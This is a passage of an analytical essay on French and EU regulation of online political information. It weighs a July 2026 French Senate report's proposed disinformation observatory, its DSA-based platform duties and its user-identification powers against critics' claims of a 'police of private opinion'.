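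Governments could reply that democracy worked. The press published the documents, courts heard challenges, and legislatures debated the programmes and wrote rules for them, as France's did in 2015. Tréguer (2017), in *Intelligence Reform and the Snowden Paradox*, sees such laws as part of a strategy by which liberal states legalise their agencies' internet surveillance to secure and expand it.

The later growth of the black boxes supports Tréguer's view. But legalisation also made the programme easier for opponents such as La Quadrature du Net to challenge in court than a secret one would have been.

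Bernard Benhamou, who heads a French institute on digital sovereignty, is more concerned with commercial data. In *Les conséquences démocratiques des mutations de la surveillance numérique* (2024), he argues that the extraction of personal data, which he considers central to online advertising, now increases the risk of interference and manipulation. The best-known example is Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users. It is doubtful that its targeted messages changed many votes, but opponents and journalists have difficulty answering a campaign that can tell each group of voters something different.

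The EU responded with a 2024 regulation requiring that people be able to find out who paid for a political advertisement and why it reached them. Civil-liberties campaigners can support such a rule fairly easily because it restricts what advertisers do with data without limiting what ordinary users can say. Proposals to act against false or manipulative posts are more contentious.

### The 2026 Senate report on domestic manipulation

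In July 2026, nine months before a presidential election, the French Senate's culture committee published a report on the regulation of online information, *Rapport d'information* (Lafon, Evren and Robert, 2026), with 56 recommendations. According to the official summary, *Les zones grises de l'information* (Sénat, 2026), the main worry is manipulation from inside the country. The French agency Viginum detects foreign manipulation online, but the authorities depend largely on the platforms' goodwill to deal with the domestic kind.

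A week later, on 15 July, Atlantico published Epelboin's *Délit "d'ingérence intérieure"* (offence of "domestic interference"). According to the headline, the Senate drew on the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, to propose a "police de l'opinion privée". According to the introduction, domestic interference is a vague concept and the plan would overhaul the surveillance of opinions. Here too, the editors may have written the headline and introduction, so any mistakes in them may not be Epelboin's.

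The headline is wrong about the offence, because none of the 56 recommendations would make domestic interference a crime. Two would create other new offences. One would protect speech by punishing platforms that delete a news outlet's content without giving it notice and time to respond. The other would cover defamation, insult or discrimination that an AI system produces through someone's negligence.

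The senators' proposals do build on the DSA. Under that law, a platform is not liable for illegal posts it doesn't know about, but platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess and reduce "systemic risks", including disinformation. Platforms that fail to do so can be fined up to 6 per cent of their worldwide turnover. The senators want to add an explicit definition of disinformation and grade it by risk. They also want the European Commission's election guidelines to impose stricter duties to remove content, and even to suspend recommendation algorithms during a campaign.

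"Police de l'opinion privée" can mean either a private police force for opinions or the policing of private opinions. The first meaning is closer to the senators' recommendations, which offer little support for the second because they deal with what people publish and how platforms spread it. The first recommendation is an independent observatory that associations and researchers would supply with information. If the observatory saw a serious threat to the quality of information as an election approached, it could urge platforms to change their algorithms or make an offending user "invisible".

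The observatory could only urge platforms to act, and it would have to refer other matters to the broadcasting regulator Arcom or the commission that supervises the presidential campaign. But a platform that faces large fines for tolerating disinformation may find it safest to comply. The user could then lose their audience in the last weeks of a campaign even though no judge had found that they broke the law. "Quality of information" is also a very loose test for such a serious step, and the recommendation doesn't specify who would appoint the observatory's members.

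French law already has a better model. In the three months before an election, a judge can order measures against false information spread on a massive scale by artificial or automated means, and has 48 hours to decide. The senators consider the scope of this procedure very restricted and want it used more. A judge applying a narrow definition is slower and will miss some manipulation, but the person concerned can at least contest the order.

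Serraf (2026) also criticised the report in *« Ingérences intérieures »*, a column Atlantico ran the same day. Its introduction presents the report as expressing concern about how opposition parties "influence" voters on social media. The report's recommendations don't single out the opposition, and its three rapporteurs are a centrist, a conservative and a Socialist. The observatory would also be able to act when candidates were treated unequally, which could help an opposition party as easily as hurt it. The danger is that a later government might find ways to influence the observatory's choices.

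Two less prominent recommendations may matter more than the observatory to anyone concerned with surveillance. One would let investigators identify people suspected of press-law offences in more cases than they can now. The other would set clear conditions and a deadline for hosting companies to hand over data that identify a user. France's press law of 1881 applies to ordinary citizens who post online as well as to journalists, so these powers could be used against anyone accused of defamation or false news.

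The case for them is fair, because a victim of defamation can't sue an author nobody can identify. But they would also make anonymous political speech riskier and extend the use of identifying data from copyright and terrorism cases to cases about what people say.
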